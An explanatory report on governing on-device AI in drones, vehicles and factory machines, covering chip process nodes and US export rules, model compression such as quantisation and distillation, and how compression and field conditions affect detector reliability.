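# Governing small on-device AI in drones, vehicles and industrial machines

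## What on-device AI and mature-node chips are

On-device AI runs on a computer inside the machine it serves, without needing a data centre. It can let a camera drone follow a cyclist, a car brake for a pedestrian, or a robot arm pick parts out of a bin. The models are small compared with those behind chatbots. Most do a single job, such as finding vehicles in a picture, on a chip that draws between half a watt and a few tens of watts. Engineers often call the field edge AI because the computing happens at the edge of a network, where the data is collected. An edge module is a small, low-power computer sold for running such models. Nvidia's Jetson series is the best known.

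In training, developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers are good. In inference, the finished model applies those numbers to new data. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this split as the technical basis of edge AI, with training done in data centres and compressed, specialised models then running on processors such as the Jetson. Training the smallest models does not always need a data centre. A developer can adapt a free, already trained detector to a new kind of object in hours on one gaming graphics card.

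### From camera frame to motor

Suppose a drone is following a truck. The drone's camera delivers 30 frames a second, one every 33 milliseconds, and each frame has about two million pixels. Software shrinks each frame to the AI model's input size, often 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to the model.

The model here is an object detector, which gives each thing it finds a class ("truck"), a bounding box (the rectangle around the object) and a confidence score. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that a box may surround the object perfectly, partially or not at all, and that the class may be wrong. The best detector they could find in 2023 reached about 65% mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a model finds with how well it places the boxes. The drone's software then discards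 every detection below a confidence threshold the maker chose. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also more real trucks.

A typical detector processes each frame separately, so a second program, the tracker, links the detections across frames. The tracker uses the truck's last position and speed to predict where its box should appear next, then pairs that prediction with the nearest new box. If the truck passes behind a tree, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a few frames in case the detector finds it again.

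The controller then turns the position into a command. If the camera sees 80 degrees from side to side and the truck sits 100 pixels right of centre in a 640-pixel-wide image, the drone is pointing nearly 15 degrees to the left of it. The controller commands a turn in proportion to that error and calculates how fast each propeller must spin. Small circuits then vary the current to each motor, the drone turns, and the camera captures the next frame from a slightly different viewpoint. In a car, the same chain ends at the brakes and steering, and in a factory arm, at the motors in the joints.

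Only the detector in this layout is a neural network. The tracker and controller are ordinary code of a kind engineers have written for decades, and a cheap microcontroller can run them. Some newer systems combine several of the steps in one network. Very little in the chain depends on what the machine is for. A filming drone and an attack drone can use the same detector and tracker, but the filming drone's controller keeps it ten metres from the truck, while the attack drone's controller reduces that distance to zero.

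### Why the model sits on board

Cars need on-device AI mainly to avoid delay. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second. If sending an image to a data centre and getting an answer back took a tenth of a second, the car would travel another three metres before it began to react, and mobile connections are often slower than that. Miller and Lohn conclude that autonomous vehicles must run their models locally and continuously. Ordinary driver assistance already runs locally. Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplies much of the car industry's camera software, puts its basic system on a chip at the windscreen, where it handles collision, lane-departure and pedestrian warnings. The company says over 230 million vehicles have its driver-assistance products.

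Military drones face a different problem, jamming. CSIS reports that in Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between front-line units and their headquarters, and that Russian forces have blanketed whole areas with GPS interference. A remotely piloted drone can't be controlled once it loses its link, but one that carries its own detector can get from camera frame to motor command without radio. CSIS describes drones already flying in Ukraine with autonomy software on embedded processors. Sending the computing to a nearby vehicle or command post would be of limited help. Miller and Lohn point out that an enemy who destroys that hub disables every device that depends on it, and that the radio traffic can give away a soldier's position.

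Links also fail without enemy interference. A factory robot whose camera watches for human hands in its work area has to stop when one appears, even if a network switch has broken. CSIS describes a similar case, in which a factory sensor detects an anomaly and shuts down a machine without waiting for the cloud. Miller and Lohn note that a broken connection to a surgical robot can threaten the patient's life.

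Privacy is another reason to run AI on the device. A factory owner may well care about it because the robot's camera films workers and unreleased products all day. Miller and Lohn give the example of the iPhone, whose face recognition runs on the phone because Apple's privacy policy rules out doing it in the cloud.

Running AI on the device limits the computing power available. A board that runs a top detector in the laboratory is too heavy for a small drone and would drain its battery. OPT-175B, a large language model from 2022, needed 16 data-centre processors at once. Developers therefore shrink their models by storing the numbers with fewer bits (quantisation) or by training a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation).

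Running AI on the device also makes it harder to regulate. The operator of a cloud model can log requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. Once a model runs on a drone's own board, its developer can do these things only if the drone's maker has built in a way to do them.

### Process nodes and the two official lines

A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, given in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means that more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into the same area, usually with less energy per operation. According to IEEE Spectrum, the number referred to the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the flow of current, until around 2000, when simple shrinking stopped working. Its article *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* gives the example of Intel's 22 nm chips of 2011, which had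 26 nm gates and 8 nm fins. The number "had by then absolutely no meaning", said Intel veteran Paolo Gargini. It is now used as a generation name, including by regulators.

Older transistors are planar, meaning they lie flat on the silicon. In a FinFET, the channel stands up as a fin and the gate wraps around it, which reduces current leakage. The fins matter because the legal definitions mention them.

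US law distinguishes older logic chips from advanced ones in two separate sets of rules. The first is attached to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* defines a legacy logic chip as one from the 28 nm generation or older, and excludes FinFETs. The industry calls legacy chips "mature-node chips." The second set of rules covers export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs. The bureau's *Definitions of Terms* classes a logic chip as advanced-node if its process is 16/14 nm or less, or if its transistors are non-planar. Intel's 22 nm chip counts as advanced because its transistors are non-planar.

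People often miss the gap between the two lines. In the Fortune article *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*, Lim (2024) says that US export controls define legacy chips as everything larger than 16/14 nm. *Thin Ice*, a report on Chinese chip production by the research firm Rhodium Group, keeps the definitions separate and traces each to its own rule.

### Chips that run neural networks

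Neural networks can run on chips made with older manufacturing processes. Kneron's KL520, for example, is a 40 nm chip that draws 500 milliwatts. Kneron (2021) lists body, gesture and object detection among the chip's functions and smart door locks among its uses. The K210 is a Chinese chip with a built-in accelerator for convolutional networks, the standard type for images. According to Kendryte (2018), it is made on TSMC's 28 nm process and has a temperature range of -40°C to 125°C, which suits it to outdoor machines. Sipeed also offers the chip on a ready-made board (*K210 module core board*).

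Mobileye's EyeQ4, launched in 2018, is a much stronger chip from the same generation. STMicroelectronics makes it on a 28 nm process, according to Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*. Fierce Sensors' *Moving Closer to Automated Driving, Mobileye Unveils EyeQ4 System-on-Chip* reports that it performs more than 2.5 trillion operations a second on about 3 watts. Rhodium Group says the industry calls 28 nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many cars and industrial machines.

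But many edge modules, including the Jetson Orin, use newer processes than 28 nm. Samsung makes Orin on an 8 nm process, and Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding the module in Russian attack drones. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) lists up to 275 trillion operations a second, roughly a thousand times the K210's peak, at 10 to 60 watts. JetsonHacks (2021), a site for Jetson developers, gives the processes of the two earlier generations.

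| Chip | Process | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneron KL520 | 40 nm | 28 nm or larger |
| Kendryte K210 | 28 nm | 28 nm or larger |
| Mobileye EyeQ4 | 28 nm | 28 nm or larger |
| Tegra X1 (Jetson Nano) | 20 nm | between the two lines |
| Xavier (Jetson Xavier) | 12 nm | 16/14 nm or smaller |
| Orin (Jetson Orin) | 8 nm | 16/14 nm or smaller |

So "mature-node" describes only part of the hardware at issue. These chips all fall below the performance thresholds that US rules set for AI chips, they are cheap next to data-centre processors, and almost anyone can buy them. Analog Devices' MAX78000, a microcontroller with a neural network accelerator, lists from $10.60 each in quantities of a thousand. NVIDIA markets its Orin Nano kit to "developers, students, and makers" and sells it through partners. The US also does not control the supply of chips at 28 nm and above. Rhodium Group estimates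 that China made around 31% of the world's legacy chips at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015.

### What compute controls were designed to do

Export controls on AI chips were aimed instead at the training and large-scale running of frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, in data centres. In October 2022 the US began requiring licences to export chips above a set performance level to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the reasoning most clearly in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It argues that large foundation models could improve weapons and speed up military planning, and that developing them takes chips with very high processing power. The bureau tightened the rules in 2023 after learning that some uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The "AI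 diffusion rule" of January 2025, which the Trump administration soon moved to repeal, had the same focus. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an attempt to regulate sales of the most powerful AI chips and the storage of advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The debate in Washington in 2026 was still about such hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) covers the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop the smuggling of US chips to China and other adversaries.

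The bureau lists autonomous weapons among its concerns, but it focuses on large models that would help a military design and operate them, rather than small detectors inside the weapons. Consistent with that focus, it told chip factories in 2023 to treat as a warning sign any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in data-centre processors. Orin has about 17 billion transistors and uses a kind of memory common in phones and laptops.

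### Compliant and hostile makers

Regulators of on-device AI face two kinds of manufacturer. A compliant manufacturer wants to sell its products legally, so a regulator can influence it by threatening to withhold market access. For example, a carmaker needs approval to sell its cars, and a company that makes factory robots needs customers whose insurers and safety inspectors will accept the product. A hostile manufacturer, which may be a state at war, an armed group or a smuggling network, doesn't need legal access to a market.

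The Bureau of Industry and Security draws a similar contrast in its 2025 rule. It says that some chip designers and packaging companies have a long history of compliance, while others buy through shell companies or may understate a chip's performance so that the factory will not ask for a licence. The bureau therefore published lists of approved companies and required licences from the rest, unless they could show that their chips fell outside the controls.

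The distinction between compliant and hostile makers depends on whether a regulator has leverage over them and implies no moral judgement. A defence ministry can follow its own country's law and still be a hostile maker to a foreign export regulator, because the regulator has nothing the ministry wants enough to make it obey. Hostile makers also build with parts from compliant ones. Nvidia and its distributors obey export law, but Jetson modules have still reached Russian drones. A rule that binds the seller can raise a hostile maker's costs or slow its deliveries, but how much depends on how many other sellers there are.

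A useful way to check a proposed control is to ask what happens if the maker ignores it. If a car's emergency braking fails its test, the authority can refuse approval, and the carmaker can't sell the car until it fixes the fault. A workshop that assembles attack drones never applies for approval, so the threat of refusal has no effect on it.

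## How a capable model is made to fit on a cheap chip

A developer running a model on a small board faces three limits: how much memory the board has, how fast the chip can read that memory, and how many operations the chip can do per second. The developer can work out which limit will matter for a given model with a few lines of arithmetic. It differs between object detectors and language models, which explains most of what cheap chips can and can't do.

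### Memory, bandwidth and operations

A model is mostly a long list of numbers, its parameters. Each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, and a byte has eight bits, so:

*memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A language model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter and 2 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version won't run on a board with 8 GB in total, because the operating system, the camera frames and the model's own working data also need memory. The 4-bit version leaves 6 GB for them.

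Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). For every token, an ordinary language model has to read all its parameters again. That sets a ceiling:

*tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory*

At 51 GB/s, the 2 GB model can produce at most about 25 tokens a second, and the 8 GB version about 6. The Chinese chip designer Rockchip does the same calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits in *RK182X 让设备真正“听懂、看懂、思考”*, a slide deck for customers. The model needs about 70 GB/s to produce 20 tokens a second, which keeps up with a human reader, and 350 GB/s to produce 100 tokens a second.

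Detectors run into the third limit, the number of operations a chip can do per second. A small detector does roughly 10 billion multiplications and additions on each frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.3 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 TOPS, the unit chip makers use for this capacity. Bandwidth matters much less, because a small detector has only a few million parameters, which take up a few megabytes.

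The language model needs less computation than the detector but uses the full 51 GB/s of memory bandwidth. It does about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 4-billion-parameter model needs only 0.2 trillion operations a second to write 25 tokens a second.

Unlike when it generates an answer, the chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together and read the parameters only once, so operations become the limit again. Processing a 128-token prompt takes about a trillion operations with the 4-billion-parameter model, and a picture can add hundreds more tokens.

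### The datasheet of a 22 nm chip

Rockchip's RK3568 is a common processor for industrial boards and connected devices. The board maker NORCO lists it as a 22 nm chip, which puts it between the CHIPS Act's threshold for legacy chips and the export rules' threshold for advanced ones. Rockchip's *RK3568 Datasheet* (2024) lists a neural accelerator with up to 1 TOPS of performance and support for up to 8 GB of memory over a 32-bit connection.

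The TOPS figure comes from the number of multipliers and their clock speed. According to CNX Software's *Rockchip RK3568 processor to power edge computing and NVR applications*, the accelerator has 512 units for 8-bit numbers and runs at up to 800 MHz. Each unit does a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so 512 × 2 × 800 million gives about 0.8 trillion operations a second. The datasheet's 1 TOPS would require a clock speed of nearly 1 GHz. The fastest memory the chip supports makes 3,200 million transfers a second of four bytes each, which gives a bandwidth of 12.8 GB/s.

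On paper the detector needs less than a third of the chip's capacity, but in practice it needs nearly all of it. Seeed's *Model performance benchmark(FPS)* lists YOLOv8n, the smallest model in a popular family of detectors, at 34 frames a second on the RK3568. YOLOv8n needs a little under 9 billion operations a frame, so the chip is doing about 0.3 trillion useful operations a second. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the think tank RAND, gives a figure of 80 billion operations a frame for the larger YOLOv8m. Seeed lists that model at 6.5 frames a second, or about 0.5 trillion operations a second. The multipliers are idle much of the time, either because data hasn't arrived or because a layer's shape doesn't fill them. A developer who plans on getting a third to a half of the advertised TOPS will be roughly right.

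The language model reaches the chip's limits sooner. Its 2 GB fit easily in the chip's 8 GB of memory, but the memory bandwidth of 12.8 GB/s limits it to no more than 6 tokens a second, well below reading speed.

### The power budget

All three limits are partly limits on power. Each multiplication uses a little energy, and fetching a number from a separate memory chip uses far more. A designer can add multipliers, raise the clock speed or widen the memory connection, but the board then uses more power and gives off more heat.

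Suppose a small drone has a 50 watt-hour battery and uses 150 watts to hover, so it can stay up for 20 minutes. Adding a 15-watt computer cuts that to about 18 minutes, and a 60-watt one cuts it to about 14, before counting the extra weight. Power use also matters in a sealed factory camera, which often has no fan, because a chip slows down when it gets too hot.

Newer manufacturing processes help mainly because smaller transistors use less energy per operation. By their makers' figures, Mobileye's 28 nm EyeQ4 performs about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, and Nvidia's 8 nm Orin performs about 4.6 trillion at its upper power setting.

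Software sets the trade-off between speed and power on a given chip. NVIDIA released an update that let existing owners of its Jetson Orin Nano kit run the same chip faster, with a higher power draw. The update raised the kit's computing speed from 40 to 67 TOPS and its memory bandwidth from 68 to 102 GB/s.

### Distillation, pruning and quantisation

A model of 600 billion parameters would take 75 GB even at one bit per parameter, so rounding alone cannot fit it on an 8 GB board. The developer has to start from a smaller model and make it as good as possible.

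Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a small one, the student. The developer picks a student network that will fit the device, runs the teacher on many examples, records its outputs, and trains the student to reproduce them. Given a picture of a truck, the teacher might assign 90% to "truck", 9% to "bus" and 1% to "tree". An ordinary training label would contain only the word "truck", while the teacher's percentages also show that this truck looks somewhat like a bus and hardly at all like a tree.

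Training needs a single number for how far apart the two models are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*divergence = sum over classes of teacher's probability × log (teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)*

If the student gives 70% to "truck", 10% to "bus" and 20% to "tree", the divergence is about 0.19. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the divergence, which is zero when the two sets of percentages match.

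With language models, developers often train the student on the teacher's written answers instead of its percentages. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its 671-billion-parameter model R1, and produced students as small as 1.5 billion parameters. The device runs only the student, so it doesn't need the hardware the teacher ran on. Qwen2 with 1.8 billion parameters, which is close in size to the smallest student, generated about 14 tokens a second on Rockchip's 8 nm RK3588 processor, according to CNX Software's 2025 report on Rockchip's RK1820 and RK1828 accelerators.

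Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least. The developer scores each parameter, often by its size, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and trains the network a little longer so that the rest can compensate. The developer repeats these steps until accuracy starts to drop.

Scattered zeros do little to speed up a network on most chips, which multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. Many developers therefore remove whole channels, the parallel feature maps inside an image network, which leaves a smaller but regular network that any chip can run faster. A layer's work grows with its input channels times its output channels, so halving both cuts the work to a quarter. As a compromise, Nvidia's recent chips can skip two zeros in every group of four parameters. The Orin Nano's 67 TOPS rating assumes these zeros, and a network without them gets about half that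 speed.

Quantisation stores each remaining number with fewer bits. For example, a developer might quantise a group of parameters between −0.6 and 0.6. At 8 bits, whole numbers from −127 to 127 cover that range, so one step is 0.6 ÷ 127, or about 0.0047. A parameter of 0.25 is stored as 53, which stands for 0.2504. At 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so one step is about 0.086. The 0.25 parameter is then stored as 3, which stands for 0.257, and a parameter of 0.04 rounds to zero.

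One unusually large parameter can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the group contained a 6.0, each 4-bit step would be ten times as wide, and almost everything else would round to zero. With smaller groups, a large parameter affects fewer others. The *RK1820/RK1828 AI Accelerator Development Guide*, from the Chinese board maker Forlinx, sets up language models with a separate step size for every 32 parameters. If each step size takes 16 bits, this adds half a bit per parameter, and the 2 GB model takes 2.25 GB.

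The network's intermediate results, called activations, also need a range, but the developer can't get it from the stored model. Forlinx's procedure uses a set of sample inputs, which the software runs through the network to measure how large the activations get.

Forlinx uses 8 bits for both parameters and activations in detectors, but 4-bit parameters and 16-bit activations in language models. The 8-bit format suits detectors because they need fast multiplication, and the RK3568 has 512 multipliers for 8-bit numbers but 128 for 16-bit ones. In language models, shrinking the parameters matters most because it reduces the data the chip has to read. Accuracy losses range from almost nothing to about five percentage points in results that the electronics supplier DFRobot lists for Rockchip accelerators.

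### Compiling for a particular chip

A quantised model still has to be compiled into instructions for a specific accelerator. In Forlinx's guide, the developer exports the detector from the training software to ONNX, a common exchange format, then specifies the target chip, the number formats and the scaling of the camera's pixel values. In this case the compiler also quantises the model during the build. Such compilers generally also merge neighbouring layers so that intermediate results need not travel out to memory and back, decide where to store each block of data, and divide the work among the accelerator's cores.

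For Rockchip's newer accelerators, the result is two files, one with the compiled network and its instructions and one with the parameters. Together they make up the installed model, the version that runs on the device. Forlinx's sample detector takes 3.5 milliseconds to prepare each image and 24 to process it on the accelerator, which just fits within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

The files don't carry over to other hardware. *Rockchip RKNN Export*, by the detector developer Ultralytics, lists eleven Rockchip chips, and the user must choose one for each export. Some networks also use operations that an older accelerator lacks. For example, Seeed marks several newer models as unsupported on the RK1808.

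A carmaker that changes chips therefore ends up with a different installed model, even if the trained model hasn't changed. A workshop that answers to no regulator has little extra work to do. Forlinx's conversion tools run on a desktop PC, although the more accurate quantisation method for language models needs an Nvidia graphics card. Anyone with the model's file can convert it without the developer's knowledge.

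### How quickly models are shrinking

Developers have also become better at training small models from the start, so a new small model can match an older large one. Puri measured this for open language models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took the results of more than 5,000 of them from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

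For each date, Puri then looked at all models above a given average score and noted the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year, halving roughly every three and a half months. It also dropped at the other four levels between 30% and 50%. At the tenfold rate, a task that needed a 10 GB model at the start of the year would need only a 1 GB model at the end.

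Puri warns that a model with a high score may not be useful, since many people suspect developers of tuning their models to the tests. The dates are also uncertain, because he dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file. A model that improved later under the same name would appear to have been that good from the start. Puri expects few such cases but did not count them.

The tenfold figure also comes from a single middling score on a leaderboard where the best model reached 52%. The year it covers probably ended around May 2025, when Puri consulted most of the online sources. The tests were all in text, so they are little guide to how fast detectors or robot-control models are shrinking, and a detector small enough for a 22 nm chip has much less room to shrink.

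Chip sellers describe the same trend for 2026 in stronger terms. Rockchip's slides rank Qwen 3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the earlier Qwen3-VL-8B, which has twice as many parameters. Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, made a much larger claim. Demaitre (2026), in *Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge*, quotes him as saying that models that fit on an entry-level module now match the accuracy of last year's models of 600 billion to a trillion parameters. An 8 GB module can hold at most about 16 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the number of parameters needed for that accuracy would have to have fallen at least 37-fold in one year. Demaitre's account includes no benchmark to support the claim, and Talla was launching a product. Small models are surely catching up with older, larger ones, but a jump of this size looks doubtful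 outside selected tests.

### The small models and modules of 2026

Many current small models take in more than text. A vision-language model reads an image and a question and answers in words, so it can report that a worker has no helmet on even if nobody trained a detector for helmets. Qwen3-VL-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B are two that run on edge hardware. A robot-control model (or vision-language-action model) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements for the robot's joints. Many produce a short sequence of movements at once, so the arm keeps moving while the model computes the next sequence. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, with 3 billion parameters, is one of these.

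The modules sold for such models differ more in bandwidth than in anything else:

| Chip or module | Rated TOPS | Memory | Bandwidth | Tokens per second, 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RK3568 | 1 | up to 8 GB | 12.8 GB/s | 6 at most |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 51 at most |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 78 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 60 at most |
| Rockchip RK1828 | 20 | 5 GB | hundreds of GB/s | 88 measured |

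The Orin Nano Super kit launched at $249, according to the technology site tbreak. NVIDIA's top-of-the-range kit, the Jetson AGX Thor, starts at $3,499. According to NVIDIA, delivery drones from Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, carry the Orin Nano Super, and those from its competitor Zipline carry the larger Orin NX.

NVIDIA (2026) announced the Orin Nano 2 in August and expects to sell it in the first half of 2027. The company promises twice the inference performance of the Super, and the Super's performance using 40% less power in the 15-watt mode. But rated TOPS rise by only 16%, and bandwidth by 18% if the 120 GB/s in Premio's *What Is NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2?* is right. NVIDIA credits improved multiplying units as well as memory, so the doubling may well be real for images and long prompts. At that bandwidth, though, the ceiling for generating text rises only from 51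 to 60 tokens a second.

Rockchip addressed the bandwidth problem with the RK1828, an add-on accelerator that has memory stacked on top of the processor and tens of thousands of tiny vertical connections between the two. DFRobot lists its speed as 61 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which requires reading about 4 GB 61 times a second, or over 200 GB/s. Rockchip also compares the RK1828 with a rival whose name it partly masks, evidently Nvidia's Orin NX with 8 GB. On a 3-billion-parameter model, Rockchip measured 103 tokens a second at 11.4 watts for the RK1828 and 36 at 26 watts for the rival, or 0.11 joules per token compared with 0.73. A seller's test of a competitor deserves some suspicion.

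The stacked memory does not help a detector. CNX Software reports that, in tests, two image networks ran no better on the RK1828 than on the accelerator built into the RK3588, even though the RK1828 has 20 TOPS and the built-in accelerator has 6.

Even with this much bandwidth, a vision-language model is slow for a control loop. On the RK1828, DFRobot lists 118 milliseconds for Qwen3-VL-4B to process an image, another 111 to the first token, and about 11 for each token after that. A ten-token answer therefore takes about a third of a second, and a car at 108 km/h travels ten metres in that time. Such a model can choose where a drone should look next, but a small detector is still needed to track an object.

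### What fits on a mature-node chip

Seeed's measurements for the RK3568 are a fair guide to what an inexpensive 22 nm chip can do. They exclude the time needed to prepare the image and sort the results, so a finished product will be somewhat slower.

| Task | Model | Speed on the RK3568 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find faces in a small image | RetinaFace (mobile) | 156 frames a second |
| Read a number plate | LPRNet | 143 plates a second |
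| Find vehicles and people | YOLOv8n | 34 frames a second |
| Trace a person's posture | YOLOv8n-pose | 23 frames a second |
| Find vehicles and people, more accurately | YOLOv8s | 15 frames a second |
| Find objects from a typed description | YOLO-World | 7 frames a second |
| Prepare an image for outlining any object | MobileSAM | 1 frame a second |
| Transcribe live speech | Zipformer | 5 times faster than speech |
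| Transcribe speech with a larger model | Whisper base | slightly slower than speech |

The drone that follows a truck does not need a newer chip than this. The small detector runs at 34 frames a second, fast enough to keep up with the camera. With the more accurate YOLOv8s, the developer can run the detector on every second frame and use the tracker for the frames in between. The RK1808, an older Rockchip part, runs YOLOv8n at 42 frames a second. TechInsights' *Rockchip Electronics RK1808 AI Processor* identifies it as a 22 nm chip too. Face recognition at a door, fault detection on a production line and pedestrian warnings in a car are similar jobs, because each is a narrow task that uses a small image network.

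A machine needs a newer chip when it has to look in many directions or understand open-ended instructions. A car running YOLOv8m on eight cameras at 30 frames a second would need 8 × 30 × 80 billion operations, or about 19 trillion a second. The RK3568 can do less than a tenth of that, and the 28 nm EyeQ4, at 2.5 TOPS, also falls far short, although carmakers have long managed with smaller, specially designed networks. Robot-control models are out of reach because each image takes so much computation. If an image becomes 300 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 1.8 trillion operations just to process it. That would take nearly two seconds at the RK3568's full rating, so a robot arm would be acting on an out-of-date image.

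Language models are the least certain case because their main limit is memory bandwidth, which depends more on how a chip connects to its memory than on its transistors. The accelerator seller Geniatech lists the RK1828 as a 20 nm part. Rockchip doesn't state the process in its slides, and it suggests pairing the chip with a host as modest as the RK3568. If Geniatech is right, two chips made without an advanced node can together run an 8-billion-parameter model three times as fast as a person reads. The pair isn't yet cheap. CNX Software found the RK1828 development kit at $1,029 and guessed that the module alone would cost a few hundred dollars. Stacking memory on a processor is also difficult to manufacture, even when the processor's transistors are old.

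## How compression and field conditions change a model's reliability

Developers rarely test the version of a model that ends up inside a machine. They usually test the model at full precision, on a powerful graphics card, with a standard set of photographs. Before it reaches the machine, somebody rounds its parameters, perhaps prunes it, and compiles it for one chip. The machine's maker also picks a camera, a way of shrinking the picture and a confidence threshold. All of these steps come after the developers' test, and each can change what the machine detects.

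Rounding can change individual decisions without changing the average. Suppose a car's software discards every detection with a confidence below 0.50. The original model gives a distant pedestrian 0.51 and the installed model gives 0.49, so the software discards the detection. If the reverse happens in another frame, the overall score stays the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this effect in three small chat models and their 8-bit copies. The copies complied with harmful requests about as often as the originals, but the verdict changed on 3 to 10% of individual requests.

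Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, writes that inspectors for military buyers review one model file, but optimisation and quantisation then turn it into another, and devices in the field are hard to reach for a second check. Reading the new file doesn't help much. Jan Ernst, director of AI at Latent AI, told Tzoumas that people can only probe how a model behaves and hope that their tests are representative. The white paper comes from Latent AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells edge AI software, but Kaya's measurements support the basic point.

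### How developers score a detector

Most published detector scores come from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. The usual score is mean average precision, and its calculation starts with how well the detector's box matches the hand-drawn one:

*overlap = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together*

If a truck's true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. That counts as a correct detection if the cut-off is 0.50 and as a mistake if it is 0.75.

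Now suppose the photographs contain four trucks and the detector makes four reports. Sorted from most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong and right, and the detector misses one truck. Precision, the share of reports so far that are right, is 1 at the first truck found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The missed truck counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. COCO repeats the calculation for each of 80 kinds of object at each of ten cut-offs between 0.50 and 0.95, then averages the results.

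The score is therefore useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how often a particular machine will fail. A detector that scores 40% doesn't necessarily miss six trucks in ten, because a box can be good enough to steer a drone by and still fail at six of the ten cut-offs, as the shifted box above does. The score also covers the whole range of confidence levels, while a machine runs at the one threshold its maker chose.

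### Small and large detectors

In 2023, Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest models in the YOLOv7 family. The largest scored about 57% but was too demanding to run on a small drone. The smallest had a twenty-fifth of the parameters, needed a sixtieth of the calculations, and could run on a low-power chip. It scored 38.7%. Miller and Lohn described the drop as about 35%, although their figures give 32%. The small model also made more mistakes and gave lower confidence scores on a photograph of soldiers and trucks.

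In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a similar figure in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. It says the best detectors available on edge devices perform roughly 30% worse than their "lab-based variants". The figure probably compares two unrelated detectors, rather than measuring the loss from compression or from leaving the laboratory. Carnegie's links point to a survey, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), which lists the smallest YOLO26 model at 39.8% and the best of its rivals at about 56.5%. The first score is about 30% lower than the second. Both scores come from COCO photographs, and the detectors belong to different families, so neither is a variant of the other.

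The September 2026 version of the survey adds preliminary scores for a newer family, YOLO27:

| Comparison | Smallest | Largest or best | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv7 family, 2023 | 38.7% | 56.8% | 32% |
| YOLO26 and its best rival | 39.8% | 56.5% | 30% |
| YOLO26 family | 39.8% | about 53% | 25% |
| YOLO27 family, preliminary | 42.3% | 60.4% | 30% |

Small detectors have improved as much as large ones, so the gap between the smallest and largest models in the family is 18 points for YOLO27, the same as in 2023.

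Nearly all of this gap comes from choosing a smaller network. Rounding adds little to it for detectors. Sapkota and Karkee report that YOLO26 scores almost the same at 8 bits as at full precision, and that careless calibration caused a small drop in earlier versions. Distillation can also preserve most of a model's performance. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of image models that includes a student that performs close to its teacher with roughly an eighth of the parameters. But the teacher has almost 7 billion parameters, so the student still has several hundred million, compared with 2.4 million in the smallest YOLO26.

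A maker with a slightly better chip can recover much of the loss. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) introduced DEIMv2-S, the first detector with fewer than 10 million parameters to score above 50% on COCO.

Miller and Lohn judged in 2023 that open detectors were not reliable enough for automatic targeting, even after further training on the right kind of images. But they expected some adversaries to tolerate lower performance. A compliant maker may hold a product back because of a poor score, but a hostile one can send more drones to compensate.

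### Distance, weather and decoys

Even on COCO, detectors do much worse when objects are small in the picture. DEIMv2-S scores 70.3% on large objects and 31.4% on small ones. The much larger DEIMv2-X scores 75.9% and 39.2%. Compared with its predecessor of about the same size, DEIMv2-S gained 4.6 points on large objects but only one point on small ones.

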